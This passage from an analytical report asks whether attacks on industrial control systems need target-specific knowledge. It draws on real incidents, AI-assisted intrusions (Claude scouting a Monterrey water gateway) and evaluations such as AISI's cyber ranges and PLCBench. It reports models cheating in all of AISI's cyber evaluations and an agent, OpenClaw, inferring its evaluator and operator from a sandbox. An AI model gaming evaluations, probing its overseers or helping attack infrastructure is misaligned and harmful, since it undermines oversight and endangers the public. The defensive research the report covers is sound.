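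Colonial's own staff stopped the pipeline in little more than an hour because they could not yet be sure of this. It stayed shut for five days. Gas stations across the Southeast ran out of fuel, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks. The company paid about $4.4 million in bitcoin, and the authorities later recovered most of the bitcoins.

DarkSide did not need the process comprehension that Cary and Cebul's imagined pipeline attacker needs, because Colonial's operators already knew how to shut the pipeline down safely and the attack gave them a reason to do it. Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* recounts a similar case from the year before. In February 2020, ransomware spread from an American gas company's offices into its control network and locked the screens that staff use to monitor the process. The ransomware did not touch the controllers, and the company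 never lost control of the process, but it shut down for about two days.

An attacker can't rely on a shutdown like this, because the owner decides whether to stop operating. Another company might have kept pumping and sent its bills late. DarkSide does not seem to have wanted the shortage, since it announced afterwards that it was after money and did not mean to cause trouble for society.

### Water controllers with factory passwords

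NotPetya and DarkSide both attacked office computers, which are similar everywhere. The claim that serious attacks depend on knowledge of the particular target is supposed to be strongest for industrial sites, which differ from one another, so attacks on many industrial sites at once are a harder test of it.

In November 2023 a group called CyberAv3ngers, affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard, attacked controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics. One of them ran a booster station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, that pumps water to two townships. According to Hammer, the controller was connected directly to the internet and still used its factory password. The attackers put a message on its screen, and the operators took the controller offline and ran the station by hand. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*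 (2026), issued with six other agencies, reports at least 75 compromised devices in that campaign. At least 34 of them belonged to water and wastewater systems, according to Hammer.

The group picked its victims by the make of their equipment. It replaced the valid control programs with its own code, which it could do without understanding those programs. The result at each site depended on what the controller had been doing and whether the staff could manage without it.

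A few weeks later, in January 2024, attackers guessed the password to a control screen in Muleshoe, Texas, and a water tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes. Green and colleagues had taken on almost the same task on their testbed, where most of the work went into hiding the flood from the operators. The Muleshoe attackers evidently didn't hide the overflow. They also had less need to match addresses to equipment, because the screen they used was designed for operators. The Virginia Department of Health's *Cybersecurity Awareness Month* repeats an alert that several pro-Russian groups, including the one linked to Muleshoe, look for exposed remote connections of this kind, and that some of their attacks have done physical damage.

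### Poland's wind and solar farms, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in cold and snowy weather, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that heats nearly half a million customers' homes. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national incident response team that investigated, compares the attacks to arson because the attackers made no demands and only caused destruction.

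They attacked the substation that connects each farm to the grid. These substations normally have no staff, and a small controller reports to the regional distribution company and accepts its commands. The farms had much of the same equipment and many of the same weaknesses.

| Equipment | Weakness the sites shared | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| Combined firewall and remote-access gateway | Reachable from the internet, with no second check at login | Entered through it, then wiped its settings and logs |
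| Hitachi controllers, at most of the farms | Factory account still active, and no check on the origin of new firmware | Loaded corrupted firmware, so that the controllers restarted endlessly |
| Mikronika controllers | Factory password | Deleted their files |
| Converters that link older devices to the network | Factory password | Reset them and made them unreachable |
| Operators' computers, at some farms | Password chosen by the installer | Erased their data |
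| Hitachi protective relays, in two cases | File access left on, against the manufacturer's advice | Deleted files the relays need to start |

Almost everything in the table is product knowledge or general technique. The corrupted firmware had a version number that none of the farms used, so the attackers probably got the original elsewhere and prepared it for the product rather than for any one site. At least part of the attack was automated and went through each substation's devices in order of network address. CERT Polska notes that companies in this industry commonly use the same accounts and passwords at several facilities, so one stolen password may have given access to many of them.

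Small local differences still mattered. Where someone had changed the password on the operators' computer, the attackers failed to guess the new one, and the computer survived. When the automatic attack failed on one device, it did not continue to the later addresses in that part of the network.

The attackers did some reconnaissance. They altered settings on an operators' computer on 8 December, and on Christmas Day they scanned the network and tried to log in at every farm with Mikronika controllers. Sandworm spent far longer, at least six months, inside Ukrainian companies before the 2015 blackout. However, the attackers in this case destroyed so many records that they may have been present for longer than the surviving records show.

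The distribution companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to risk interrupting generation too, though it says that even the loss of all 30 farms would not have destabilized the Polish grid at the time.

At the large heating plant, by contrast, intruders had been in the network between March and July, taking screenshots, searching machines with "scada" in their names and stealing the password database. CERT Polska suspects but can't prove that the same people tried to erase the plant's computers late in the year. Security software stopped the erasing program on more than 100 machines, and a slightly altered version also failed. The attackers had probably studied this site longest, yet they achieved the least there because they used their knowledge to spread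 a generic wiping program that generic security software could stop.

The attackers seem to have chosen the manufacturer only because they could get in. Someone had earlier stolen its firewall settings and posted them on a criminal forum. Rid and McBurney had doubted that target information would ever be on general sale, but they were too optimistic about the details needed to break in. Nobody could have learned from the forum post how the company's production lines worked, but an attacker who only wanted to erase files did not need to know. CERT Polska thinks a language model wrote part of the program that erased the files, and found that this part was slower than overwriting whole files.

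In August 2026 the team disclosed another victim, a smaller heating plant that serves about 50,000 people. According to the reconstruction in CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers reached the plant from one of the wind farms. The distribution company ran a private mobile network for its equipment, and a faulty setting let any device on that network contact any other. The attackers searched the network and found a controller at the heating plant that still had its factory password. They used it to get into the plant's control systems, which they explored for a week.

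On the 29th they switched several Siemens controllers to a stopped state and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and the plant's water treatment shut down. Maintenance was under way, and the staff at first blamed a contractor's engineers. The staff restored the controllers from backups, and the outage was short, so no customer lost heat or electricity.

The attackers needed to know which devices were controllers and how to stop them. They did not need to know what each controller did, though an attacker trying to damage the turbine would have needed to. Even in this crude attack, an attempt to reach some of the plant's motor drives failed because the attackers tried the usual network port and the drives used a different one. CERT Polska attributes this to incomplete reconnaissance.

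Analysts disagree about who was responsible. According to the encyclopedia article *2025 cyberattack on Polish power grid*, CERT Polska traced the attackers' servers to a group often called Berserk Bear, while ESET and Dragos named Sandworm. If ESET and Dragos are right, the attackers had spent ten years learning about grid equipment in Ukraine. They may have known little about any one Polish farm, but a beginner might still not have been able to do the same.

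### American water systems in 2026

The Iranian campaign against American controllers resumed on a larger scale in 2026 and became more precise. According to the FBI and its partner agencies, the attackers used the manufacturers' own programming software to connect to exposed controllers made by Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and Siemens. They copied the control program out of the device, changed it and loaded it back, whereas the attackers of 2023 had overwritten it blindly. Some of the changes disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could enter a dangerous state without warning. At one victim, the altered program still ran the equipment downstream but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits.

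Somebody must have read that victim's program carefully enough to tell one part from the other. The attackers therefore needed details about the target, but they could get them from the controller after connecting to it, without a spy, a stolen diagram or months in an office network. Green and colleagues found that a program copied from a controller can be very hard to interpret without the engineers' comments. The agencies don't say how long it took to interpret the program or at how many sites anyone did so.

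CyberAv3ngers seems to have put most of its preparation into products. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises research by Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 found more than 65 servers that the group had rented and equipped with legitimate engineering software. Between March and June 2026, one server gained tools for another family of industrial equipment every month.

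At the end of July, a wave of attacks hit U.S. water utilities, centred on two related models of Rockwell controller (Environmental Science & Engineering Magazine, *FBI, EPA warn of cyberattacks targeting PLCs at multiple U.S. water utilities*). The attacks hit more than 30 systems in Minnesota alone (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). CISA later counted over 100 exposed systems, in at least 12 states, that attackers had targeted in July. The usual weak point was a controller connected directly to a cellular modem (SecureWorld, *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*). The government tentatively blamed Iran.

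CISA's figure counts systems that attackers targeted, many of which may have suffered little harm. At others, the attackers changed passwords and network addresses, and TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* mentions boil-water notices and plants that had to switch to manual operation. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) records floods and losses of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes.

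The same alert points to a reason the attackers could hit so many places. Outside firms had set up similar networks for several victims, so an attacker who had got into one could expect to find much the same at the next. When a contractor installs one design for 20 customers, an attacker needs something closer to knowledge of a product than separate knowledge of 20 targets.

Staff who could run equipment by hand limited the harm at Aliquippa, and probably at many of the utilities hit in 2026. This protection may be weakening. New Hampshire Bulletin's *Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for NH’s water suppliers* (2026) reports that the water plant in Concord, the state capital, runs with less than half the staff it would need without automation and remote control.

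### Precision or scale

In 2013, Ralph Langner already expected attacks like these. He thought it naive to take comfort from Stuxnet having been built for Natanz, because its tactics could be used against other targets. Most power stations, substations and chemical plants, he argued, use standard systems from a handful of suppliers in each industry, often in similar or identical configurations. An engineer who knows a control system from one plant can use most of that knowledge at another with the same product, which is why job advertisements ask for it. An attacker can therefore give up some sophistication and reliability and hit many sites at once. Langner thought that attacking a single substation would be nearly pointless, but that attacking several at once could set off a cascading failure of the grid.

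The natural barrier Cary and Cebul describe depends on the differences between sites. They accept that attackers who know one manufacturer's devices will find parts of the next attack easier, but add that many smaller manufacturers share the rest of the market, which makes plants even more varied.

The evidence favors Langner's view that attackers can repeat an attack at many sites. The Polish farms and the American water systems surely differed in many ways, but this did not protect them, because an attacker who wants to disable a controller doesn't care what it is connected to. The differences that did protect equipment were simpler, such as a changed password or an unusual port. Langner also predicted that attackers could strike openly and then strike again, because owners would take well over a year to fix the weaknesses. In July 2026, more than two and a half years after Aliquippa, attackers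 were still finding water controllers connected directly to the internet.

He was less accurate about what scale would achieve. The Polish attackers did roughly what he had described, and the grid was never in danger. To cause a cascade, they would have had to choose sites that mattered to the grid at that hour and stop them generating, not just cut their communications. That requires knowing how the whole network is loaded, which is as specific to the target as the wiring of one plant and probably harder to find out. An attacker who relies on many crude attacks may therefore still have to study the larger system, even without studying each site in it.

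The natural barrier does exist for attackers who want a designed physical effect. CERT Polska reports no lasting damage to the turbine that the attackers stopped, and stopping it was much easier than wrecking it would have been. The altered control programs of 2026 come closest to combining precision with scale. Even then, someone apparently had to read and change a program written for one site, and the agencies describe such careful changes at only one victim. The barrier would be much lower if an attacker could read the program on every controller quickly and with little effort.

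### Which serious attacks need particulars

These cases don't contradict the claim if a serious attack is one that produces a chosen effect in a particular machine and stays hidden. None of them did that without knowledge of the site. Only the 2026 alteration of safety limits came close, and for that the attackers first obtained the site's own program.

The claim is false if seriousness means total damage. NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage by the official estimate, while the known physical effects of Stuxnet and Triton were limited to one plant each. The claim is also false for short interruptions of a service, as the Colonial Pipeline attack showed, though that interruption depended on the company's decision to shut down the pipeline.

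Strategic value is harder to judge, because it depends on what the attackers want. The American agencies think the Iranian campaign escalated in response to hostilities with the United States and Israel. Almost any water utility will do as a target for this kind of retaliation, and alarming headlines from a dozen states may be more useful to the attackers than one wrecked pump. But a government that needs a particular radar or power station to fail on a particular night gains little from attacks whose results it can't predict. NotPetya was poorly suited even to general harassment, because it damaged Russian companies and helped bring American sanctions on Russia.

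The evidence is thinnest for deaths and injuries. Hammer writes that no cyberattack has delivered contaminated water to an American tap, and investigators have not blamed any of the attacks described here for a mass poisoning or an explosion. This record is consistent with the view that serious physical harm requires detailed knowledge of a site, but it may also reflect luck, mechanical safeguards and alert staff. Attackers who switch off the alarms at many plants don't need to know which one will have an accident.

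## AI systems that do the reconnaissance themselves

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run a command, read the result and decide what to do next. Attackers have begun to use agents inside their victims' networks. An agent doesn't need to have learned anything about the victim in training, because it can collect the details while it works, much as a human intruder does. But some details are hard to find from inside a network, and searching for them can alert the victim.

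### A water utility in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used two commercial AI services, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, to help break into Mexican government organisations. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's files. It counted nine government victims, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, while Dragos counts 11. Another victim was the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey metropolitan area, and Gambit asked Dragos to help with that case.

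Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 of these files, most of them attack scripts the models had written. Claude did most of the technical work. It planned steps, wrote tools and fixed them when they failed. The GPT models processed the stolen data and turned it into reports in Spanish.

The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to gather intelligence there. Claude found a server running a vNode gateway, which passes data between industrial equipment and office computers and lets staff monitor and control the equipment through a web page. Claude identified the gateway as a possible route to the utility's operational technology and recommended it as a priority target. The attacker had not asked Claude to look for industrial systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*,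 and Dragos saw no sign that the attacker knew much about them.

The gateway's login page required only a password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation and other public sources, then made lists that combined factory passwords with ones specific to the utility. It ran two rounds of automated guesses, and both failed. The attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere on the network. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached any control system or learned anything about how the water system operated.

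| What the attacker needed | Where Claude got it | Kind of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| That the gateway existed, and its place on the network | The survey of the office network | Private target particulars |
| What a vNode gateway does | Probably training, the gateway's own web page, or both | Product knowledge |
| Which passwords the manufacturer sets | Documentation and other public sources | Product knowledge |
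| The password this utility used | Claude guessed and failed | Private target particulars |

Claude found the first item within hours, although it was probably not in any training set. The last item, a password, stopped the attack, but factory passwords are easy to guess. The Polish substations and American pumping stations that still had them would probably not have stopped the same agent.

Dragos concluded that the models sped up the work using publicly known techniques, but contributed no new industrial capability. Claude wrote the attacker's main tool, a 17,000-line program, and kept revising it during the intrusion. It also turned a basic system for controlling infected machines into a fully working one within two days. Dragos estimates that development took hours instead of the usual days or weeks, and says that an intruder working by hand would have needed considerably longer to map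 the network and pick out the gateway.

That comparison is based on Dragos's experience, since nobody ran the same intrusion without AI. Recognising the gateway was also a fairly modest achievement. The people who broke into the large Polish heating plant had searched for machines with "scada" in their names, which requires almost no knowledge of industrial control. Monterrey is more unusual because the attacker didn't have to think of looking for industrial systems.

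Dragos argues that firewalls and passwords are no longer enough, and it has a commercial reason to say so because it sells monitoring for industrial networks. That also gives it a reason to exaggerate what the AI did, yet it said plainly that it had not seen AI systems attack industrial sites on their own. This makes its low estimate of the models' industrial skill more believable.

Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* argues that far more attackers know office networks than know industrial ones, and the firm's larger worry is that AI can direct the first group towards industrial targets. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, a notice from the body that shares threat information among water utilities, also warns that the number of capable attackers will grow. Both seem right that more people will be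 able to attack industrial sites, but the Monterrey intrusion is weak evidence that they will want to. The attacker gave up on the gateway after two failed rounds and returned to stealing data, which suggests that a thief who is shown an industrial system may not care enough to pursue it.

A few months later, American agencies were more alarmed about attackers who did want industrial systems. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), from NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, warns that people are using AI and public information to write attack scripts for a common family of controllers. The agencies say AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time this takes. In the terms of this report, the AI is helping with general technique and product knowledge. The attackers learn about each site in other ways. They use internet scanning services to find exposed controllers, then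 read data from them, which the agencies think is meant to help them understand the sites before they disrupt anything. The advisory describes preparation and possible consequences, and reports no physical damage.

AI can also help attackers read stolen data, a task that Green and colleagues expected to be a major obstacle for those with little skill. SOCRadar, a security company, says that in the wider Mexican campaign an OpenAI model analysed data from 305 servers at the national tax authority and produced 2,597 structured reports. A small group of people could hardly have read so much so quickly. The number of reports doesn't show how many were correct, and describing an office server is much easier than explaining a plant's control program.

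### "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower"

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures the same abilities on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or measuring attacks and defence. AISI previously relied on puzzles in which a model breaks into a server and finds a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute wanted a harder test because people post solutions to public puzzles online, so the answers may be in a model's training data. The puzzles also need little reconnaissance, because every machine is usually visible to every other one and a quick scan reveals the whole network.

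On a real network, an attacker has to explore, follow false leads and backtrack. Ghanem says a range should contain, for example, a document on one part of the network that reveals how another part is arranged. An attacker has to notice the document and remember it when it becomes useful. Tools that generate ranges automatically tend to lose such connections, so AISI builds its ranges by hand.

One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from the first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced that month, was the first model to finish it. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

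The other range, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview did not finish it in April. But AISI pointed out that the model got stuck on the parts that simulate ordinary IT, so the failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* confirmed that a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. The one clear failure, on Cooling Tower, was therefore out of date within weeks, without Anthropic releasing a new model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. AISI's list of posts up to late October 2026 mentions no later result on Cooling Tower, although the institute has tested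 newer models for other purposes.

These results are good evidence that agents can collect details about a target at run time. AISI made the ranges itself, so the models had presumably never seen the addresses, accounts and connections they needed. They had to find each one and use it to reach the next machine. An agent could not have got through 32 steps just by repeating what it had learned in training.

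Success also depends on how much computing an attacker pays for. AISI let the models use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text they read and write, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit. An agent that can keep exploring a network as long as the attacker pays for computing could replace some of the skilled people who, in Slayton's analysis, made Stuxnet expensive.

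The Monterrey attacker relied on commercial services, whose providers can in principle watch for abuse and close accounts. Nobody can do that with a model that anyone can download and run. AISI found in 2026 that the downloadable models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

High scores may overstate a model's ability. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability, so a model may sometimes reach the goal by a route the designers didn't intend. This matters less for reconnaissance than for other skills, because a model usually has to discover something about its surroundings to cheat.

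AISI saw an especially clear example of such discovery when it put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running untrusted programs. Although AISI had taken some precautions to hide where the agent was, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research. It could not have learned from its training data which organisation was running it that day.

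### From a controller's address to a physical effect

Finding a controller is only the beginning of an industrial attack. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested in *PLCBench* whether AI agents, starting from a controller's network address, could cause a lasting physical effect.

The experiment used four commercial PLCs from different manufacturers, connected to computer simulations of four processes, such as filling a tank or heating a liquid. Each agent received the controller's address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and live readings from the process. It was not told which protocol the controller used, which address in the controller corresponded to which device, or what the control program did. It had an hour and 100 actions to find out. A run succeeded if the agent held the process in the harmful state for 30 seconds.

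Five models made 240 attempts between them, and 75 succeeded.

| Stage | Attempts that reached it, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the service through which the controller communicates | 191 |
| Read valid data from the controller | 142 |
| Changed any value in it | 141 |
| Changed a value that the process depended on | 137 |
| Kept the process in an abnormal state for five seconds | 115 |
| Kept it in the intended state for 30 seconds | 75 |

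The agents had the most trouble at the beginning and at the end. Almost all the early failures involved two of the four controllers. On one, every agent found the service, but only 12 of 60 attempts got any data out of it. On the other, only 12 of 60 attempts found the service. The agents lacked product knowledge or the skill to apply it, and some made up for this by trying things until the controller responded.

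Agents that could read a controller nearly always went on to change something important. Green and colleagues had found that matching addresses to equipment was slow, but the agents could do it by changing a value and watching whether the process responded. This was probably easier on the laboratory controllers than it would be at a large plant.

In the 62 attempts that failed late, the agent changed a relevant value but could not produce the intended physical effect. Agents did best with a single tank, where they succeeded in 25 of the 34 attempts in which they changed a relevant value. They did worst with four connected tanks, where they had to fill one while keeping the level in another within a narrow range. They succeeded in 11 of 33 such attempts, because each change in one tank disturbed the others.

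Two further experiments support this distinction. In the first, Zhou and colleagues replaced the four manufacturers' controllers with software versions that all used the same protocol. All 60 attempts then changed a relevant value, but only 30 reached the goal. That rate was slightly lower than among the attempts that had changed a relevant value on the real controllers, so easier access did not improve the agents' understanding of the process. In the second experiment, the researchers gave agents more detailed readings from the process. Successes rose from 38 to 57 out of 90, though the agents were no better at getting into the controllers.

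So an agent can acquire some process comprehension at run time, and it acquires more if it can see more. Zhou and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge about a target is "eroding friction" and that owners should not treat it as a lasting defence. The differences between models support this conclusion. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 attempts, and at least once with every combination of controller and process, while the other four models each succeeded in between five and 15. If newer models continue to improve, the overall success rate of 31 percent will soon be too low an estimate.

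Their conclusion is more convincing for protocols and addresses than for physical behaviour. The agents started with the description of the process and live readings, both of which an intruder at a real plant would have to find. They also learned by experiment, and when an attempt failed, the researchers reset the equipment and started again. No operators were watching, and the agents had no need to hide what they were doing. Holding a simulated tank too full for 30 seconds also falls far short of damaging a real one. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study damage to equipment, effects across a whole plant, or the response of staff.

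Some physical effects also take too long to observe. An agent can learn within minutes that opening a valve raises the level in a tank, but not how many months of extra pressure will wear out a centrifuge rotor. Without a replica or a good simulation, it would have to experiment on the working plant and risk exposing itself, as the Triton attackers did.

### People and defenders

Langner and Slayton both argued that the attackers at Natanz needed human sources, and AISI's ranges don't test whether an agent could use such sources. Ghanem said in 2025 that the attacker in these ranges starts with access, and that the ranges don't test whether users inside the network can be part of the attack. His team had also cut back on studies of deceptive emails because it thought others had already established that risk well enough.

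An agent that can write a convincing email may well get a password out of an employee. Getting an experienced operator to explain which pump noises worry the staff, or how long they would ignore a strange reading, is a different task because it takes a plausible reason for asking and often some trust. An agent might manage this by posing as a contractor or a new colleague, but neither the Monterrey case nor the ranges offer evidence on whether it could. OpenClaw's discovery of an operator's identity shows only that an agent can learn who the operators are.

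The other large gap is the lack of defenders. AISI says its ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and its tests don't penalize models for actions that would set off an alarm. It therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended network. The ranges resemble small businesses with poor security after an attacker has got in. Many water utilities fit that description, but a refinery or a national grid company should have better security.

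The penalty matters because agents learn so much by trial and error. Unit 42 investigated a later campaign that affected a Mexican transport organisation and municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador, though it has not established that the Monterrey attacker was involved. In April 2026 it watched an intruder struggle to collect sensitive files from one computer. The intruder ran a numbered series of scripts, each correcting the last, which Unit 42 takes as a sign that a language model was writing them. In a separate campaign against Brazilian financial companies, attackers tried to install nine versions of the same tool within two hours.

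Each failed attempt gives monitoring software another chance to detect the attack. Two rounds of password guesses at Monterrey would have been conspicuous to anyone watching the gateway. Sandworm spent months inside Ukrainian power companies, and its slow pace may partly explain why nobody stopped it before the blackouts. An attacker can tell an agent to work slowly and quietly, but then loses some of the speed that Dragos thought was the main benefit.

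Speed may still favour the attacker where monitoring exists but people respond slowly. If an agent finds the industrial gateway on the first afternoon and nobody reads the alarm until the next morning, the alarm comes too late to prevent the search. AISI said in April that it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond in real time. Tests on those ranges would give a much better idea of how many details about a target an agent can collect before defenders catch it.

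## What is public about particular targets, and what has to be stolen

An agent inside a network has to search only for information it doesn't already have. Owners, officials and journalists have put many facts about individual sites on the web, and a model trained on web text could contain some of them before an intrusion starts. How much these facts would help an attacker depends on what they are and whether they are still true.

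### Natanz on television

Iran showed much of the design of its Natanz plant on television. Ralph Langner didn't know this when he began researching Stuxnet, and believed the design was top secret and out of his reach. He later went through the footage frame by frame and studied press photographs of President Ahmadinejad's 2008 tour of the plant. He could tell from the pipes and floor markings in one photograph which stage of a cascade the president was standing beside.

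The control screens revealed the most. Engineers usually arrange such a screen to match the plant, so a picture of one can serve as a rough piping diagram. The screens at Natanz showed a cascade's pipes, valves and pressure readings, with a row of dots for the centrifuges. Langner used the dots to work out how many centrifuges were in each stage. He could also read the labels on the exhaust valves, which included the cascade and stage numbers. In 2011 he published a screenshot with lines drawn between the stages. Similar lines later appeared on the plant's own screens, and he suspects the Iranian engineers copied his idea.

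The code for Stuxnet's overpressure attack existed by November 2007. The pictures of the plant that Langner dates are from 2008 to 2012, so they came too late to help the attack's developers.

Langner needed expertise to interpret the pictures. Nuclear scientists had done most of the earlier research on the plant, and they had studied the centrifuges and paid little attention to the screens. Langner identified one pressure controller by matching it to a product advertised online. The footage never showed the Siemens controllers, and he knew the models only from Stuxnet's code. He cites unspecified "intelligence" for the make of the pressure sensors. Some of the footage comes from the control room of a smaller pilot plant on the same site, which may have differed from the main plant.

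A model trained only on text could learn this from Langner's written account, but not from the broadcasts.

Iran may have been unusually careless. One of the 2008 photographs showed a screen on which two centrifuges were shut off from their cascade, and Langner thinks no Western plant manager would have released that photograph to the press. A photograph from February 2010 shows pink notes stuck to the displays. Langner could not read them, but he says that in a Western plant such notes would most likely contain login details, so Western staff aren't always careful either.

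### RAND's search of American government data

After the attacks of September 2001, American agencies began removing maps and descriptions of important sites from the web in case terrorists used them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency asked the research organisation RAND how much this information would help an attacker. RAND's *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004) found that it would help very little.

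The researchers worked through imaginary attacks to find out what an attacker would need to know. They then searched more than 5,000 federal web pages for geospatial information, meaning anything that gives the location and main features of a place. They closely studied the datasets that looked most likely to contain sensitive facts about sites such as power plants, dams and military bases.

| What RAND counted | Number |
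|---|---|
| Federal programmes, offices and initiatives that published geospatial information | 465 |
| Datasets examined closely | 629 |
| Datasets that might be useful to an attacker | Fewer than 6 percent |
| Databases that were useful and had no ready substitute | 4 |
| Datasets an attacker could not do without | 0 |

Agencies had withdrawn all four of the useful and unique databases by the time RAND published. The researchers picked the most suspicious datasets, so the useful share of all federal data was presumably lower than these figures. But RAND said it could not rule out some special benefit to an attacker.

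Substitutes for the federal information were easy to find. The researchers looked at more than 2,000 non-federal web pages and identified over 300 sources, including companies, universities, local governments and private citizens. A federal website gave the location of one offshore platform, for example, but so did a commercial nautical chart and a Santa Barbara County map. An attacker could learn about many other sites by going to look at them.

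RAND found abundant public information for choosing a target, such as what a site is and where it stands, but little for planning an attack, such as the site's internal layout, weak points and current security. Attackers would more likely get those details by direct observation or from people who knew that type of plant. The main exception was information that revealed a little-known weak point, such as a place where much of a power grid depends on one connection.

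This study is old and covered physical attacks such as bombings. It did not look for network addresses or controller settings. But the same difference probably exists for cyberattacks, because a company has good reasons to tell the public where its substation is and little reason to say which address operates which breaker.

RAND also noted that attackers can adapt their plans to the information they have. If they can't find the layout of one building, they can choose another building or a cruder weapon. The people who attacked American water systems in 2026 had similar freedom to choose. A lack of public detail about one plant therefore protects that plant more than it protects the country as a whole.

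RAND did not study what someone could learn by combining facts from many sources, although it accepted that the combination might be worth more than the separate pieces. This question has become more important because pretraining brings together text from millions of websites. A model might connect a supplier's press release with a planning application and an engineer's description of a past job, and so describe a site in more detail than any single page does. RAND's figures don't measure how often this would work, because the researchers judged each dataset separately.

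### Passwords in web text

Passwords are among the most private details about a target, yet people publish them by mistake. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, searched for them in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which many AI developers draw training data. Leon works for Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked credentials.

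He downloaded the December 2024 archive, which holds 400 terabytes of data from 2.67 billion pages, and ran the company's scanner over all of it. The scanner looked for passwords and API keys, which are strings of characters that a program sends to an online service to prove it is authorized. To avoid counting examples and expired keys, the scanner tested each one it found and counted only those the service accepted.

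It found 11,908 working secrets of 219 kinds on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in a thousand. The most common were keys for Mailchimp, a bulk email service, with nearly 1,500 found. Developers had written these keys into the code of public web pages, where any visitor could read them, instead of keeping them on a server. An attacker could use such a key to send deceptive emails in a company's name or to steal its data.

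The title of Leon's article overstates what he showed. He could not examine the text DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had used to train its models, so he relied on the fact that DeepSeek uses Common Crawl. The December 2024 archive was probably too recent to have been used to train the models DeepSeek had released when he wrote. Developers also usually clean and deduplicate web text before training on it, which would remove some of the secrets.

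Leon worried that models trained on millions of pages with passwords in the code will advise programmers to write code the same way. He did not test whether any model could repeat a secret from the archive. Other researchers have got language models to recite training text word for word, and models are generally more likely to recite a passage that appears many times. A few of Leon's secrets would therefore be good candidates. Of the secrets he found, 63 percent were on more than one page, and one key appeared 57,029 times.

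But that key belonged to WalkScore, a service that rates how walkable neighbourhoods are, and would be little use to a saboteur. None of the examples Leon describes would give access to an industrial control system. A password that appeared once, on one utility's website, would be much more useful to an attacker but much harder to extract from a model. The attacker would do better to scan the web pages directly, as Leon did, because a scanner copies the password exactly and can check that it works.

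One of his minor findings may be more relevant to industrial targets. Some software firms had each used a single key on all their clients' websites, so anyone who searched for a firm's key could list its clients. Stuxnet reached Natanz through contractors, and an attacker who wants to get into many places might value a list of suppliers and their clients more than a password.

### Facts that go out of date

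The owner of a network can change a password in a minute, leaving a trained model with the old one. Leon's company helped the services with the most affected customers cancel several thousand of the keys it had found. A model trained on the December archive might still produce one of those keys, because it would have no information that the key had been cancelled.

The archive also contained far more strings that looked like secrets but failed the test, and a model learns from those in the same way. An attacker who asked the model for a password would probably get an invented or expired one. The attacker could find out whether it worked only by trying it, with the same risk of discovery as at Monterrey.

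Other facts, such as a power station's location, stay true for much longer. Langner says that owners of industrial equipment wait around ten years before adopting a new technology, because they want others to prove it first and because the equipment lasts so long. So an old document that names the make of a plant's controllers may still be right.

But even a plant's physical layout can change. During the years of the attack, the pipes in each cascade at Natanz were welded together, so Iran could not change the number of stages without major work, which Langner thinks inspectors would have noticed. By 2012, a control screen showed extra valves that would let operators shut off stages at either end, and there was no sign of this change in the earlier pictures.

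Developers now often train new models on newer text, which shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. The newer training data still includes the old pages, so a model may learn two accounts of the same plant without a reliable way to tell which is current.

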